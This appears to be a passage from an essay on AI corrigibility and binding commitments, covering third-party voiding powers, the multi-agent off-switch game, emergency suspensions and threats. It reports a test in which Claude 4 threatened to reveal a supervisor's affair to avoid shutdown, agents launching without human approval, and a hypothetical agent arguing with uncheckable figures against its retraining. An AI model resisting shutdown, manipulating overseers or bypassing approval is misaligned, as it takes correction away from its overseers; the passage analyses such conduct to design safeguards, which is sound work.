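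If an agent gave every instruction equal weight, a developer that had repeated an order for 100 days would need more than 100 further days to reverse it. An agent that always preferred its earliest instruction could never be corrected. But an agent that obeys new instructions after a short delay still seems corrigible. Corrigibility apparently depends on how soon a correction prevails, and nobody has found a clear point at which the delay becomes too long.

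Suppose the developer tells its agent in June to reserve July's processors for the firm and to ignore any later order to resell them. In July it orders the agent to resell. If the June instruction prevails until the end of July, the developer has to wait up to 31 days to correct the agent's decision not to resell. That may be acceptable for a sale, but it would be far too long for a malfunction. If the power to stop or change the agent is separate from the power to void its commitments, the developer can stop or change the agent immediately, and only the resale has to wait.

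A promise also differs from an old instruction because it gives the other side rights. A company's board can reverse last year's decision to sign a contract, but that doesn't end the contract.

### Corrigible to whom?

If the agent refuses to resell the processors because the holder hasn't released it, then on this question it defers to an outsider over its developer. The developer might even have a good reason, such as wanting to lend the processors to a hospital whose own computers have failed. Someone could fairly object that this agent is no longer corrigible to its developer.

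The usual reply is that someone can still correct the agent, as with the judiciary that Christiano imagined. Whoever does so also needs legitimate authority, since an agent that obeyed thieves would be correctable too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals (those on whose behalf it acts), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. When principals disagree, whose interests come first is partly a governance question that engineering can't settle. The third party holding the voiding power has a reasonable claim to legitimacy on the narrow question of whether to void a commitment, because the developer accepted its authority before the agent promised anything.

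The better reply is that refusing an order is different from resisting correction. Soares's conditions don't require the agent to carry out every task. The agent must comply if the developer tells it not to transfer the processors tomorrow, because that order stops an action. But it may refuse to transfer them to the higher bidder, because that is a new task. A developer that wants the higher price then has to arrange the sale itself, and can't easily pass the sale off as a malfunction.

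In a milder version, the agent obeys every order, including an order to resell, and the holder decides only what the firm is owed. The developer keeps full control over the agent, but the firm's protection is limited to the deposit backing the promise. That is probably enough for a promise about processors. For a promise to erase data, it seems worth giving up a little control so that the agent refuses orders to copy the data first.

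Whether the refusing agent counts as corrigible depends on the definition, which nobody has settled. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that the concept had "definitely not been pinned down yet". A developer would do better to list exactly which of its orders the agent will refuse, and check that it could accept those refusals in an emergency.

### A tax return in 2040

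In *April 15, 2040*, a short story Nisan posted in May 2021, a man asks his AI assistant to help him evade tax. The tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, so it has offered an amnesty to taxpayers who agree to stop. The deal takes effect if 90% of the people in each tax bracket sign. The man suggests signing and then cheating anyway. The assistant explains that it can sign only by committing itself never to break the agreement, even if he orders it to.

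One reader commented that corrigibility seemed incompatible with this kind of cooperation, because an assistant that began as corrigible would have to give that up to sign an agreement. Another commenter replied that such an exception would be worrying, but that two mechanisms might avoid it. One was escrow, using a "dumb incorrigible box" that releases resources under certain conditions. The other was to let the AI make uncorrectable commitments only for the duration of a single action, such as a purchase. The same commenter asked whether these mechanisms would be enough to stay competitive, and the discussion did not settle the question.

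Escrow limits how much can go wrong. An escrow that nobody can correct will pay out even when it shouldn't, but it can lose only what it holds. The story contains something similar. When the man proposes signing and then using a different assistant, his current assistant replies that it must attach a signed copy of this year's tax return. Once the authority has the return, changing or replacing the assistant achieves little. For this year's tax at least, the document could largely replace the unbreakable promise, and the assistant could remain corrigible.

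Very short commitments protect against either side later changing its mind, but not against a mistake in the action. A payment to the wrong account takes a second and may be impossible to recover. Very short commitments also require the counterparty to take its risk in small amounts. The engineering firm can't do this, because it has to spend its whole £80,000 in June. If it could spend the money evenly over July, it would risk about £2,600 a day, and the developer could commit one day's capacity at a time.

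Another commenter proposed making the AI corrigible except where an order would break the law. Readers pointed out that this could give legislators too much power, and that a user might trick the AI into thinking it was in another country. Someone also suggested keeping the AI corrigible but requiring every human party to an agreement to consent to an override, since the purpose of corrigibility is to correct catastrophic errors. This works if the catastrophe would hurt everyone who signed, but it fails if one party is attacking outsiders, which is the case where a third-party holder is most useful.

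### Two agents and one off switch

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that an agent willing to wait for a human decision may become unwilling when other agents are involved. Everything above assumes that it stays willing.

They start from the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or forbid the action. The agent is unsure of the action's value, u, and the human approves it with probability

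e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where β measures how erratic the human is. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the agent is willing to wait only when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An uncertain agent waits for the human's decision because the human may prevent a mistake. A confident agent acts without waiting because an erratic human might forbid something good. When the agent's uncertainty (σ) and the human's tendency to err (β) both equal 1, an agent that expects the action to be worth 0.48 waits, but one that expects 0.55 goes ahead.

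In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, 40% of the budget goes to the first and 60% to the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off, but when both are on, they both launch without permission.

If the second agent has already launched, waiting would give the manager the option of running only the second campaign, which the first agent thinks is bad. Launching would move 40% of the budget to the first agent's own campaign, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48, or 0.384. The variance of this gain is 0.32, so the first agent would wait only if it expected to gain 0.16 or less. The second agent reasons similarly, so both launch. They then expect payoffs of −0.10 and 0.10, although they would expect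 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that would wait when alone also wait together if the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values. The result can fail when the combined value differs even slightly from that sum. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own action behaves as if it expected 0.55 and stops waiting. Their model has only one human overseer, and the agents can't communicate or make binding commitments.

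An agent waiting for a holder's ruling could face the same temptation. If it is sure its promise is good and thinks the holder's decisions are erratic, it may deliver the processors before the holder can void the deal. Doubling β halves the range in which an agent will wait, so a competent holder makes agents easier to correct. The developer must also be able to stop a delivery that has already begun.

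Commitments might also help people keep control. Suppose the first advertising agent had to pay 0.1 whenever it launched without permission. With the payoffs in the example, waiting would then be its best choice whatever the second agent did, and the second agent would wait too. Agents should not be able to agree between themselves to cancel a promise to wait for human approval.

### An emergency in the middle of the night

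If the developer discovers at 2 a.m. that a customer is using its processors to attack a hospital, and the holder won't answer until 9 a.m., the developer should cut the customer off at once. The mandate could treat this as a suspension, which pauses the promise without ending it. The developer would have to send its evidence to the holder within a day and not sell the processors to anyone else, so that it gains little from a false alarm. The suspension would lapse after three days unless the holder had extended it or voided the promise.

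A three-day suspension is as bad as voiding for a customer who needs the capacity in ten seconds, so those deals need compensation for any suspension that turns out to be unjustified. This design also doesn't force the developer to stop if it knows about the attack but wants the revenue. The holder of the voiding power can declare that the attacker is owed nothing, but only the police or a regulator can force the developer to switch the processors off.

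*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that even historically successful emergency powers, including the Roman dictatorship, tended to expand and become normal when any of the conditions that kept them stable weakened. A developer's power to suspend promises could expand in the same way, with suspensions first during attacks, then during outages, and finally in busy weeks. Publishing every suspension and its outcome would let counterparties notice this expansion, and raising the charge for each unjustified suspension would make it expensive for the developer.

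### Commitments that are threats

Suppose the developer's agent tells a clinic in the middle of its contract that it will cut off the clinic's processors at midnight unless the clinic agrees to pay double. When the clinic complains, the developer can use the arrangement to excuse the extortion, saying that it would like to help but only the holder can release the agent from what it has announced.

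The developer's excuse is false under the separated design, because the developer can still order the agent not to cut anything off. That order costs the developer nothing, since nobody is owed compensation when a threat isn't carried out. Making the agent break an ordinary promise costs the developer its deposit. So the power to stop the agent weakens threats more than promises, if the victims know the developer has it.

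The holder should also refuse to uphold threats, and should let the clinic ask for a ruling even though the clinic never agreed to the commitment. It can be difficult to tell a threat from hard bargaining. One test is whether carrying out the commitment would leave the clinic worse off than if the agent had never approached it. If the clinic's contract ends at midnight anyway, the agent is engaging in ordinary bargaining when it demands double the price for a new one.

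### An agent that argues for its own survival

Suppose an agent has promised to serve a client with the same version of its model until December. In September the developer finds that this version leaks data and wants to retrain it. The agent tells the third party that can void the promise that retraining would ruin the client, and supports this with figures that nobody else can check.

AI systems have tried to influence such decisions in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A single contrived test is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but an AI could try to influence a holder with threats or favours as well as arguments.

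The separation of powers limits the damage, because a deceived holder can't prevent the retraining and can only make the developer pay the client. But an agent that made the same promise to a thousand clients could make retraining extremely expensive, even without intending to. The safest rule is that no promise may depend on the agent surviving or staying unchanged. The client can still get a promise of equally good service from some version of the model.

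The wiki entry *Corrigibility* describes a stronger form of corrigibility, in which an AI actively helps keep itself correctable, for instance by preferring not to modify itself in ways that could make it incorrigible. An agent with this disposition might decline to make such promises. But the entry adds that people might not want an AI to help so actively with its own correction.

One could also rely less on the agent's honesty. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* describes an approach that drops the usual requirement that the AI not manipulate people. It instead requires the human to stay vigilant enough to order a shutdown when in danger, and the AI to obey and to avoid activities, like juggling dynamite, that would be disastrous to interrupt. A holder could stay vigilant by refusing private contact with the agent, recording everything it submits, and having an independent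 evaluator check its claims.

### Which mistake is worse?

A holder can uphold a promise when the danger is real, or void one when the danger is a pretext. If wrongly upholding costs D and wrongly voiding costs H, the holder should void when the probability of real danger is above

H/(H + D)

Suppose wrongly voiding the firm's promise costs it £100,000 in revenue, and a cyberattack would do £10 million of damage. If voiding is the only way to prevent the attack, the holder should void the promise once the probability of an attack reaches about 1%. Nearly every promise voided near that threshold would have been harmless, so few firms would rely on such promises.

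If the developer has already stopped the agent, wrongly upholding the promise no longer lets the attack happen, but it might make the developer pay £50,000 it shouldn't owe. The threshold then rises to two-thirds. Because the developer can deal with the danger immediately, the holder can demand good evidence before it takes away what the firm was promised.

The threshold for suspension should be much lower. If a three-day pause costs the firm £10,000 and could prevent the £10 million attack, the developer should suspend even when the probability of an attack is 0.1%. Almost all suspensions on such weak suspicion would be unnecessary, which is another reason they have to be short and the firm should get its £10,000 back when the suspicion proves wrong.

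Expiry dates limit how long a wrong refusal can last. A holder usually does less harm by mistakenly upholding a one-month promise than a ten-year one. But the developer can walk away at each renewal, so a client that needs ten years of service gets much less from ten one-year promises than from one ten-year promise. A promise to keep data deleted can't usefully expire.

A cap on what a general stop can cost the developer would remove much of its reason to delay one, but customers would receive less compensation. If the cap is £5 million and the stop breaks a thousand promises, each customer gets £5,000 instead of £50,000. The engineering firm would need to know about the cap before it spends anything in June, and might reasonably ask how often the developer has had to stop everything.
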